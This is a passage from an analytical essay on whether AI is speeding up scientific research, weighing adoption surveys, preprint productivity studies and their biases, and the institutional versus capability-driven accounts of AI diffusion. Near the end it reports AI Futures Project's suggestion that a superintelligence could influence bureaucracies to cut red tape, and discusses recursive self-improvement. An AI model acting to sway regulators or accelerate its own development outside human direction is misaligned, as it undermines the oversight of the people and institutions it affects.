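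Until then, one can only compare the forecast with studies that measure something similar. A logistic curve from 3 percent in 2022 to 30 percent in 2030 passes through 5.6 percent in 2024 and 7.7 percent in 2025. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 3.8 percent of works in the health sciences in 2024. They left out papers that only mention AI, which lowers the share, and works that report no method, which raises it. Stanford HAI found that 5.8 percent of papers in the physical sciences and 6.5 percent in the life sciences were AI-related in 2025. Both are a little below the curve, but Stanford HAI used a different database, so the difference in method could easily explain the gap.

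Growth within a single study is a fairer test of whether uptake is slow than the level of adoption. Stanford HAI counted 26 percent more AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025 than in 2024, and they made up 6.8 percent of the total. If the total had stayed the same, that share would have risen from 5.4 percent, which is a speed of 0.25. Scientific output usually grows, so the true speed was probably a little lower.

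If the share grew at 0.25 a year, it would reach about 20 percent in 2030, close to the public's forecast and well short of the experts' 30 percent. Reaching 30 percent would require growth of 0.35 a year from 2025. This suggests that AI is entering published research somewhat more slowly than the median expert expected. But one year's growth is weak evidence, and a modest acceleration would overturn that conclusion.

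## Has research sped up where scientists use AI?

AI could save scientists time on particular tasks, help them write more papers, or help them learn more about the world. Any of these can happen without the next. A chemist who drafts a paper in half the usual time may work fewer hours instead of writing another, and a second paper may add nothing to what chemists know. Researchers have measured the number of papers far better than the time saved or the knowledge gained, because papers are easy to count.

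### Half the time, by their own estimate

In a survey by Liao and colleagues, scientists on OpenAI's free plan said they did tasks in about half the time with AI, and 45 percent reported spending time on checking. The time savings are guesses, because someone who wrote a script with AI did not also write it without AI and can't know how long that would have taken.

The scientists' estimates of the time they saved are probably too high. They had sought out the tools and were unusually keen on AI. They may remember a script that worked the first time more readily than an afternoon lost to a made-up reference. Anyone who didn't count the time spent checking the AI's output overstated the saving further.

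Even an accurate estimate would cover only the tasks that scientists gave to AI. If AI halves the time for tasks that make up a fraction *f* of the work on a paper and leaves the rest unchanged, the same person can produce 1 / (1 − *f*/2) times as many papers:

- If *f* is 10 percent, output rises by 5 percent.
- If *f* is 50 percent, output rises by 33 percent.
- Output doubles only if AI halves the time for everything.

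The median researcher in the Austrian survey used AI for about an hour a week. If AI let that researcher do two hours of work in that hour, a 40-hour week would cover what otherwise took 41 hours, a saving of 2.4 percent. Even then, a project that has to wait for cells to grow may not finish any sooner.

### More preprints from the same authors

The main evidence on output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They collected preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN). They left out the arXiv categories closest to AI, where the number of papers was rising steeply anyway.

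The study used the mixture method to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written. It counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first abstract with an estimate above 10 percent onward. It followed only authors with at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, so its results don't cover newcomers.

Kusumegi and colleagues then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among authors who never posted such an abstract. Suppose adopters went from 2 preprints a year to 3, or 1.5 times as many, while non-adopters went from 2 to 2.2, or 1.1 times as many. The ratio of 1.5 to 1.1 is about 1.36, so the estimated gain would be 36 percent. This method compares each author with their own past, so consistently prolific authors do not distort the result.

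| Archive | Preprints collected | Gain, all adopters | Caucasian names, English-speaking countries | Asian names, institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 36.2% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 52.9% | 40.0% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 59.8% | 46.2% | 88.9% |

The gains range from 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on the archive and the author's background. The figure for Asian-named arXiv authors in Asia is uncertain because the article reports 43.0 percent, but its supplement reports 37.7 percent for them and 43.0 percent for all arXiv authors with East Asian names.

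The gains look more modest in absolute terms. In a simpler model in the supplement, they are 0.83 extra preprints a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN. The average author in the sample had posted about two preprints in 2022.

Saved time alone can hardly explain the largest gains. By the formula above, halving the time for some tasks would raise output by 89 percent only if those tasks made up 94 percent of the work, which is impossible for a biologist with experiments to run. Even if a chatbot reduced writing time to zero, writing would previously have had to take up 47 percent of the work to produce the same gain. Some authors may have used the new tools to write up old, unpublished results, which would raise output only temporarily. Adopters may also have been about to post more papers anyway.

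### Do busy authors just look like adopters?

Authors can be counted as adopters only when they post a preprint, and each preprint is another chance for the detector to find signs of a language model. Authors are therefore more likely to be counted as adopters when they are posting many preprints, even if the tool doesn't help them.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 authors each post two preprints in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, 500 of them post three a year and the other 500 post one a year. Language models don't affect how many preprints anyone posts, but each 2023 preprint has a one in five chance of showing signs of language model use.

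- Busy authors who become adopters: 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, which is 244 people.
- Quiet authors who become adopters: 20 percent, or 100 people.
- Average output of the 344 adopters in 2024: 2.42 preprints.
- Average output of the other 656 authors in 2024: 1.78 preprints.

The adopters seem to have gained 36 percent, even though the tool had no effect. The match with the arXiv result is a coincidence. Kusumegi and colleagues leave out the month of first detection, when every adopter has by definition posted at least one preprint. This removes only part of the problem, because a busy period usually lasts longer than a month.

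The comparison group may add to the bias. Adopters must have posted something after ChatGPT's release, but non-adopters need not have. The non-adopters can therefore include people who posted preprints in 2022 and then left research, and their falling output would make the adopters look more productive by comparison.

Kusumegi and colleagues write that they "do not provide causal identification" and acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on an author's output. In one check, they counted authors as adopters only if a language model had written more than half of at least one abstract. The gains fell to 20 percent on arXiv, 16 percent on bioRxiv and 43 percent on SSRN, and output showed signs of rising before the first detected use. They attribute this to late detection, since authors who used a model lightly at first would already have been writing faster while still counted as non-adopters.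 But output would also rise early if authors turned to a chatbot because they were busy.

Busy periods don't explain other results as well. The gain was still 25.1 percent in fields where papers most often have a single author, so it doesn't come only from people with many collaborators, any of whom might have used a chatbot. The gains were also largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. Language models should help those authors most, but there is no obvious reason they would have more busy periods.

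*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by defining AI use differently. It classifies biomedical scientists by the average share of AI-like writing in their papers from 2023 to 2025, so a single suspicious abstract matters less. It compares heavy and light users in the same field, career stage and group of countries, with similar recent output. Heavy users published about as much as light users before 2023 and more afterwards. Matching on recent output partly guarantees the earlier similarity, but not the later gap. However, heavy users already worked in more fields before 2023, so the matching did not remove all the differences between the groups.

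If many scientists gained as much as these estimates suggest, the total number of papers should also have grown faster. Bekkerman and colleagues found a clear acceleration in computer science, where the number of papers from Asia had been rising by about 1,000 a year and rose by about 4,500 a year after 2022. They link this to language models, but AI research was also booming. In the life sciences, they found no statistically significant acceleration in any region, even though bioRxiv authors seemed to gain 53 percent. Journal articles appear later than preprints, so some of the effect may not have shown up yet.

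Language models have probably raised output, especially for authors who struggle with English, but by less than the headline figures imply. Those figures are also for chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, so the gain from today's tools could be larger.

### Polished prose is no longer a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether preprints written with a language model were as good as the rest. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its words and sentences. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

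More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication for preprints without signs of language model use, but with a worse chance in all three archives for preprints with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

The reversal on arXiv is small. After adjustment for field and month of posting, a 10-point increase on the roughly 100-point complexity scale was associated with about 2 percent higher odds of publication for unassisted preprints and about 2 percent lower odds for assisted ones. The unadjusted difference was larger, probably in part because assisted preprints tended to be newer and had less time to get through peer review.

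Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. The same pattern would appear if the research were just as good but reviewers recognised and disliked chatbot prose. Either way, editors lose a rough way of sorting submissions just as the number of submissions rises. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to rely more on the author's reputation or university, which would disadvantage the authors whom language models had helped.

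### Faster careers and narrower topics

Hao and colleagues studied scientists who use AI as a research method, mostly with tools older than ChatGPT. In the version published in *Nature*, these scientists publish 3.02 times as many papers as others, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The preprint has almost the same figures for citations (4.84 times) and leadership (1.37 years).

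The problem of repeated chances is worse here because these figures compare different people, not the same people before and after. Suppose 90 scientists publish one paper a year and ten publish ten a year, and every paper has the same small chance of using AI. The ten prolific scientists write 100 of the 190 papers, so they write just over half of the AI papers. The average author of an AI paper then publishes 5.7 papers a year, three times the overall average of 1.9, even though AI hasn't helped anyone publish more.

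In the preprint, Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they compare scientists with similar early careers, and conclude that AI itself contributes to it. The comparison makes this conclusion more plausible, but a large grant won later may lead a scientist both to take up AI and to publish more.

To study AI's effect on science as a whole, Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a region 4.63 percent smaller in diameter than samples of other papers did. Hao and colleagues also found that scientists who build on AI papers engage with one another 22 percent less.

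According to the university's summary, AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied overall. The comparison of diameters doesn't show this, because it compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the collection, so the rest could have kept the full range of topics. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because their titles and abstracts share terms such as "neural network", whatever the subject.

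Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding made almost no difference. Whether this clustering slows discovery depends on the problem. Protein structure prediction had plentiful data, and concentrating on it worked. But many of the discoveries that Amodei considers most important began as small, unfashionable projects, which are less likely to have large datasets.

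Individual scientists seem to be broadening their work. Zheng and colleagues found that the average scientist in their data published in 2.8 fields in 2025, up from 2.3 in 2022 and 15.6 percent above the earlier trend. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models began citing more books and slightly newer and less famous work. These results don't contradict those of Hao and colleagues, since a biologist can move into a new field and still choose a popular, data-rich problem there. They also concern a different use of AI, because many of these scientists used language models for writing.

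### Would these measures notice faster discovery?

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for changes across science as a whole in 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025, covering computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They measured the papers' vocabulary, length and structure, the similarity of their topics, and the number of references, tables, figures and co-authors. For each measure, they fitted a trend line that could bend in 2022 and tested whether the bend was larger than chance would explain.

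Most of the earlier trends continued. Computer science papers had been growing more alike in topic since 2015, and the trend slowed slightly after 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but much of the change disappeared when the team removed 105 standard phrases, such as those in copyright licences and ethics statements.

None of these measures tracks discovery directly. If biologists had found twice as many useful drug targets in 2025 as in 2022, their papers would probably still have had the usual sections, a similar number of co-authors and much the same vocabulary. The number of papers might have risen, but only if each target got its own paper. Much of the research published in 2025 also began before scientists had today's tools.

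The test can also miss large changes in what it measures, because it has only 11 yearly data points, three of them after 2022. The average life sciences paper grew by about 230 words a year before the break and about 540 a year afterwards, but the difference is not statistically significant. "No detectable break" can therefore mean either that nothing changed or that there are too few years to tell.

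Some trends did change in the life sciences, where the average number of figures per paper rose by 0.2 a year before 2023 and by 0.5 a year afterwards. The number of tables also grew faster. The extra figures might mean that each paper contains more research, which would be a sign of faster science, or that figures are now easier to make.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found a change that these trends don't show. In *More of the same?*, they searched more than 26,000 papers from eight fields for passages that closely resemble other papers from the previous five years. They compared the papers in each field and year with a fixed number of earlier ones so that the growth of the literature wouldn't affect the result. The share of text with a close match roughly tripled, from about 0.43 percent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 percent in 2025.

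Part of the increase is in shared ideas as well as shared wording. A language model classified 139 of the matched pairs from 2025 as making essentially the same scientific claim, over five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. But the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider them a plausible contributor but do not claim to have established the cause. Almost 99 percent of the text in 2025 still had no close match in the papers they searched.

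### More papers without more progress

Scientists publish ever more papers, but by the available measures, progress seems to have stayed level or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox". Doron-Arad and Mossel cite an estimate that the number of publications grows by about 4 percent a year, doubling roughly every 17 years. If decades of such growth have not sped up progress, a tool that helps scientists write still more papers may not either.

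Using AI could slow progress down. Reviewers and readers have limited time, and each extra paper makes it harder to find the important ones. Scientists trying to keep up with prolific rivals may also choose safe projects that lead quickly to a paper. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison with "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth". The findings of Kusumegi and colleagues fit this worry, since language models seem to have increased the number of preprints and made good ones harder to recognise.

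One reply is that the measures of slowing progress are unreliable. A well-known one, the disruption index, measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The index is:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The disruption index is 1 if everyone cites the new paper and none of its predecessors, and negative if most of those who cite it also cite the older work. But it can also fall because reference lists get longer. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both it and its references, and ten cite only its references. The index is then (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. If three of the first six add one of those references to a longer list, the index drops to −0.2, though the new paper is just as original as before. Reference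 lists in computer science grew by about two references a year between 2015 and 2022, according to Bekkerman and colleagues. Doron-Arad and Mossel also mention this weakness of the index.

But a faulty measure of decline doesn't show that progress has kept pace with the number of papers. The paradox would remain even if the rate of progress had stayed constant while the number of papers repeatedly doubled.

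Another reply is that the slowdown is real but may have happened because scientists have already solved the easier problems, so each new advance takes more work. The growing number of papers would then reflect the extra effort needed to keep progress steady, and a tool that let scientists do more research would help. This argument is stronger for AI that does part of the research than for AI that polishes the paper. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predicted structures, for example, even if nobody writes a paper about them.

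AI might also reduce reviewers' workload. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest using specialised AI agents to check a manuscript's methods and claims, though they say it is uncertain whether these would help editors look beyond surface features or cause new problems.

Finally, averages may not reveal an acceleration. If Amodei is right that a few discoveries produce most of the progress in biology, AI could double their number without visibly changing any average over millions of papers. Biologists might not notice the change for a long time, just as they were slow to see what CRISPR could do.

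## Does the adoption evidence favour the institutional account?

The argument from slow uptake rests on the claims that scientists are adopting AI slowly and that they would adopt it quickly if AI capabilities set the pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the institutional account, have rejected the first claim.

### "Already rapid"

In 2025, US Senators Heinrich and Rounds asked for advice on the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP), an initiative to speed up American innovation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, advised against creating further incentives for scientists to adopt AI. They wrote that adoption in science "is already rapid" and that promoting it further would be "pushing on a string".

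Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI adoption quadrupled in a decade across 20 scientific fields. On the log-odds scale used earlier to compare speeds, that is a rise of about 0.14 a year. Electric motors, the standard example of slow diffusion, spread through factories at roughly 0.15 a year. The same speed can therefore be called "rapid" or "slow", depending on what one is arguing against. They wanted to persuade the senators that scientists need no extra push. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they were answering people who think AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, with whom they "completely disagree".

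Their letter also says that scientists have strong career reasons to adopt AI, citing an early version of the study by Hao and colleagues. That study probably exaggerates how much AI helps a career, but scientists can still feel pressure to adopt it if they believe it helps.

The letter treats the quality of adoption as the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan had collected reports of errors in over 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. One such error is testing a model on its training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. In many of the reviews they drew on, most of the papers had errors. They take this to suggest that most AI-based research in many fields may be flawed, though researchers may be more likely to review a literature when they already suspect a problem. The letter also cites a review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID, none of which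 produced a clinically useful tool.

The letter is consistent with their view that diffusion is slow. An ecologist can train an image classifier in a week but may need years to learn how to test it properly, and journals may need even longer to find reviewers who check the code. A field that adopts AI tools quickly without these changes can end up with hundreds of flawed papers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that competition in science is so strong that productivity gains fuel an arms race and bring society little benefit.

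However, anyone who accepts the letter can no longer cite slow uptake as evidence of the power of institutions. The letter also says that scientists who don't use AI either lack the expertise or work in areas where AI doesn't apply. Universities could address the lack of expertise, but if AI doesn't apply to someone's work, the limit is in the tools.

### Could the account turn out to be wrong?

If we treat slow uptake as evidence of slow diffusion, but fast uptake as only adoption without diffusion, as this defence requires, then no rate of uptake could be evidence for or against the institutional account.

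Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They write in their guide that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, and that its core is a picture of how AI affects society rather than a specific forecast. They also call it as much a prescription as a prediction. For example, if companies and governments let AI systems act without supervision, the forecast could fail even if the advice against doing so was sound.

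Narayanan and Kapoor were more ambitious in the original essay, where they said they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They have since named some conditions under which they would be wrong. The clearest appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies develop and deploy such a system within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

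Their position on recursive self-improvement is less clear. The guide says the thesis holds even if AI systems improve themselves, but a footnote says it is more likely to be wrong in that case. In a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke with the past.

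None of these conditions concerns how many scientists use AI. But if the four stages of invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion are right, a better model will show up in benchmarks at once, in surveys of scientists some time later, and in the pace of discovery only after laboratories, journals and funders have changed how they work. If discovery sped up sharply within a year or two of a new model's release while those institutions stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the institutional account. The account can therefore be tested, but discovery is much harder to measure than uptake.

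### Are the tools good enough yet?

The other claim in the argument is that if capability set the pace, scientists would be adopting AI quickly, or at least using it more deeply. One objection is that today's tools may not be good enough for deeper use, in which case a capability-driven forecast would also imply shallow use for now.

The joint statement in Asterisk supports this objection. Its signatories from both camps would not be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They expect AI to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work, but not necessarily where high assurance is required. A system that does well on average can still fail in ways that no human would, so a chemist can't let it run an expensive experiment unsupervised.

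The best reply is that people also neglect tools that are good enough. For almost a year, very few ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models, as noted earlier. Use also varies widely among OpenAI's researchers, who all have the same tools. Differences in their tasks must explain some of that variation, but habit and skill probably explain some too.

The two sides also disagree about which account unreliability supports. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among the things that slow the process of turning a model into a product, so an unreliable model fits their account. Forecasters who expect fast progress see reliability as another capability that AI will acquire. Until this disagreement is settled, biologists' avoidance of an unreliable agent can't count as evidence for either account.

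There is a similar disagreement about self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute their slow development to the need for careful tests on real roads. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, development is slow because AI systems need far more data than people do, and that could change.

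This is a good argument about driving, though teenagers start with years of experience with how objects and people move. It is weaker for much of science. An AI system that learned from very few examples might need fewer patients in a drug trial, but the trial would still have to run for two years to show whether the drug causes harm after two years.

### New papers about old models

Another objection is that the evidence is out of date because research takes time to publish. Structural biologists, for example, take about 16 months to get from data to publication. Forecasters who expect fast acceleration mostly make claims about future systems, so they can reasonably say that a study of how scientists used GPT-4 provides little evidence about those systems.

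A delay in publication affects the measured level of AI use more than its growth. Siler estimated that language models influenced 57 percent of articles published in 2025. If those articles reflect how people wrote a year earlier, and use kept spreading at the speeds seen in his data, the true share among scientists writing in 2025 would have been between 76 and 81 percent. For foundation models, a delay of 16 months would mean that the 1.5 percent share of papers in 2024 corresponds to about 2.5 percent of the research then under way. But a constant delay shifts the adoption curve in time without changing its slope. The finding that scientists adopt AI faster for writing than for research doesn't depend on the delay.

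The stronger reply uses recent data, which the problem hardly affects. In OpenAI's study from the second half of 2026, scientists with access to the company's best models still used them mostly for reading and writing, so old models can't be the reason. But the tasks people use AI for may change more slowly than the models do, so even recent data may partly reflect habits that scientists formed with older models.

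Some of the delay is institutional. A better AI model wouldn't shorten the five months between depositing a protein structure and making it public unless journals and authors changed how they publish.

### Forecasts that don't need chemists

The third objection applies to forecasts in which AI research speeds up first, inside AI companies. AI Futures Project lists AI companies, the government and the military as the adopters that matter most in its scenario, and does not include chemists or biologists. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own tools, so the usual barriers to diffusion would hardly slow them.

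In November 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". If the contributions simply add, AI would account for 80 of the extra 100 percent, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

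Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic, which commissioned the study, redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *Iron Makes Iron* also cites sceptics who note that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. The result covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than the messier work that fills most research jobs.

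Even a real doubling wouldn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of this feedback, each improvement leads to another that is a fixed fraction of its size, and the process sustains itself only if that fraction is at least 1. If the feedback is a fifth as strong as it needs to be, the fraction is 0.2, so an initial improvement of 1 leads to further ones of 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. If it is a tenth as strong, the total is 1.11. AI would still speed up its own development, but each gain would be smaller than the last. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

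Defenders of the institutional account reply that even a runaway loop inside a company would leave external obstacles in place. AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could help with those obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It admits that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories, but doesn't think these are insurmountable.

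A superintelligence may well be able to persuade a regulator, but it would still need laboratories and time for experiments. So the objection shows that we shouldn't use today's surveys to predict what happens inside AI companies, but in medicine or chemistry the question of adoption would still arise, only later.

### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

AI Futures Project also disputes the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast a technology spreads. Their essay's example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To adopt it, a hospital has to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan just types the question. AI Futures Project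 cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals.

The 76 percent figure conflicts with the American Medical Association's finding that about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Clinical decisions include more than diagnosis, but that difference is hardly enough to explain a sixfold gap. The samples may also differ, as they did in the surveys of scientists. AI Futures Project's only support for the higher figure is that one of its members, a doctor in the San Francisco area, finds it about right.

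Another of its figures looks too high. The share of legal professionals using AI reportedly rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. That is a rise of 2.8 on the log-odds scale, more than three times as fast as the rise Elsevier found among researchers. Some of the increase probably comes from different people answering the second survey.

A better point in the reply is that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed how they shop. A scientist who uses AI for one hour a week may polish a cover letter or find the idea for their next three years of work, and most measures of depth would treat the two alike. This weakens the argument that present use is unimportant, but it doesn't show that scientists are getting such ideas from AI.

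How well the argument about bold adopters fits science depends on what they produce. Thousands of laboratories benefited from AlphaFold's free predictions without being bold themselves. A single group that discovered a new drug target with AI could help everyone in the same way. But a drug aimed at that target would still need trials in ordinary hospitals, and AI Futures Project itself says even the most aggressive hospital is probably pretty careful.

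Narayanan and Kapoor haven't answered the reply point by point, because they think most of it doesn't address their argument. Their guide does offer a useful counterexample in air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. No rival can set up a competing control tower, so a bold adopter can't force others to modernise. Universities do compete, but mostly for papers, grants and reputation, and they can gain all of these without making more discoveries.

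### How far the evidence should move anyone

An observation supports one account over another only if it is more probable on the first than on the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. One multiplies it by the odds one gave the accounts beforehand:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the institutional account is true) / P(observation if the capability-driven account is true)

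Suppose, for illustration, that the observed pattern of broad but shallow AI use among scientists has a probability of 0.8 on the institutional account and 0.5 on the capability-driven one. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so someone who started with even odds would raise their probability for the institutional account from 50 to about 62 percent. That is a small change, although people sometimes present this evidence as decisive.

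Most of the disagreement is about the second number. The table keeps the first at 0.8 and starts from even odds each time.

| Probability of broad but shallow use if capability sets the pace | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of the institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 89% |

To reach 90 percent, one would have to think that broad but shallow use had less than a 9 percent chance of occurring if capability set the pace. That seems implausible, because shallow use is fairly likely on the capability-driven account too if the tools aren't yet good enough for deep use or the data describe old models. The behaviour of other scientists is hardly relevant to forecasts in which acceleration begins inside AI companies.

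The joint statement in Asterisk is the best evidence on what fast forecasters expect, and it suggests a high number. In it, the *AI 2027* team agrees that until strong AGI exists, AI will spread through the economy fairly gradually, as industries come to trust it and build new ways of working around it. Their median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Members of both camps had earlier looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop, and to their surprise found none. If both accounts lead people to expect much the same until about 2029, surveys from 2026 can't do much to separate them.

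Shallow use counts most against a bolder claim, that today's models are good enough to transform science and that only capability matters. Someone who believed that should have thought broad but shallow use unlikely. Amodei's forecast doesn't commit him to the claim, because his five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists.

The probability of 0.8 that the institutional account gives to broad but shallow use may also be too high. It leaves only 0.2 for every other outcome, including deep use and almost no use. If the account's defenders would have been equally comfortable with broad or narrow use, and with deep or shallow use, they should have given each of the four combinations 0.25. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.25/0.5, and the same observation would lower the probability of the institutional account from 50 to 33 percent. An account that can explain any outcome is harder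 to refute, but it also gains less support when one of those outcomes occurs.

Surveys, studies of wording and counts of AI papers all suggest that use is broader than it is deep, but it would also be a mistake to count them as three separate observations. If scientists mostly use chatbots for writing, for whatever reason, all three kinds of study will show it. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each would raise them to about 4.1 and the probability to 80 percent, which would be right only if the three results were independent given each account.

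Finally, the example assumes that one of the two accounts is true. A third possibility is that the time experiments take limits the pace of science, however capable the tools and however flexible the institutions. Broad but shallow use could be just as likely under this account as under the institutional one. If each of the three accounts starts at a probability of one third, and the third also gives such use a probability of 0.8, the institutional account rises only to 38 percent.

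### Observations that would separate the accounts

A better test would look for something that is likely on one account and unlikely on the other.

| Observation | If capability sets the pace | If institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of use after the release of a much better model | Jumps within months | Rises gradually, whatever the release dates |
| Depth of use of the same tool under different rules, funding or training | Much the same | Very different |
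| Depth of use in fields with similar institutions but tools of different quality | Follows the quality of the tools | Much the same |

A jump in use after a release is hard to interpret because it can come from curiosity or better product design. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Its early growth came largely from people who were curious about it. Product design caused a jump when GPT-5 began choosing the "thinking" models automatically. A useful test would measure use after the curiosity had passed, on tasks that only the new model could do. OpenAI's estimate of how many requests would take a person four hours or more would be a good measure if the company repeated it before and after each release.

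Comparing journals with and without AI policies comes close to testing whether rules control adoption, and the result is evidence that they don't. But nearly all of the policies allowed the use of AI, so authors had few restrictions to follow. The comparison also doesn't measure deep use, where institutions should matter more, because a scientist can't open a hospital's patient records with a private chatbot account.

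A funding agency could test the institutional account by giving 200 laboratories the same AI agent and giving a random half of them extra staff and a year without reporting duties to reorganise their work. If that half used the agent much more deeply than the rest, institutions would clearly matter. If all 200 used it to the same depth, and use rose everywhere when a better agent arrived, the results would strongly support the capability-driven account.

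Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold is the closest so far to a real test of whether the quality of a tool affects its uptake. It compares proteins within the same field, so the journals, funders and laboratories involved are similar. Uptake was greatest where AlphaFold offered scientists the most, as the capability-driven account implies. But AlphaFold fitted into scientists' existing work, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the result and still expect slow progress with tools that don't fit.

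The signatories of the joint statement in Asterisk, who come from both camps, said they were working together on measures that could distinguish their two predicted futures before either arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents pass the capability thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They think passing a threshold is necessary for such effects but not always sufficient, and they accept that passing one would make their own thesis much harder to defend. If agents became reliable enough to run a biology project and biologists still used them mainly for editing three years later, weak tools would no longer explain the shallow use, and the institutional account would have much stronger evidence than it has now.
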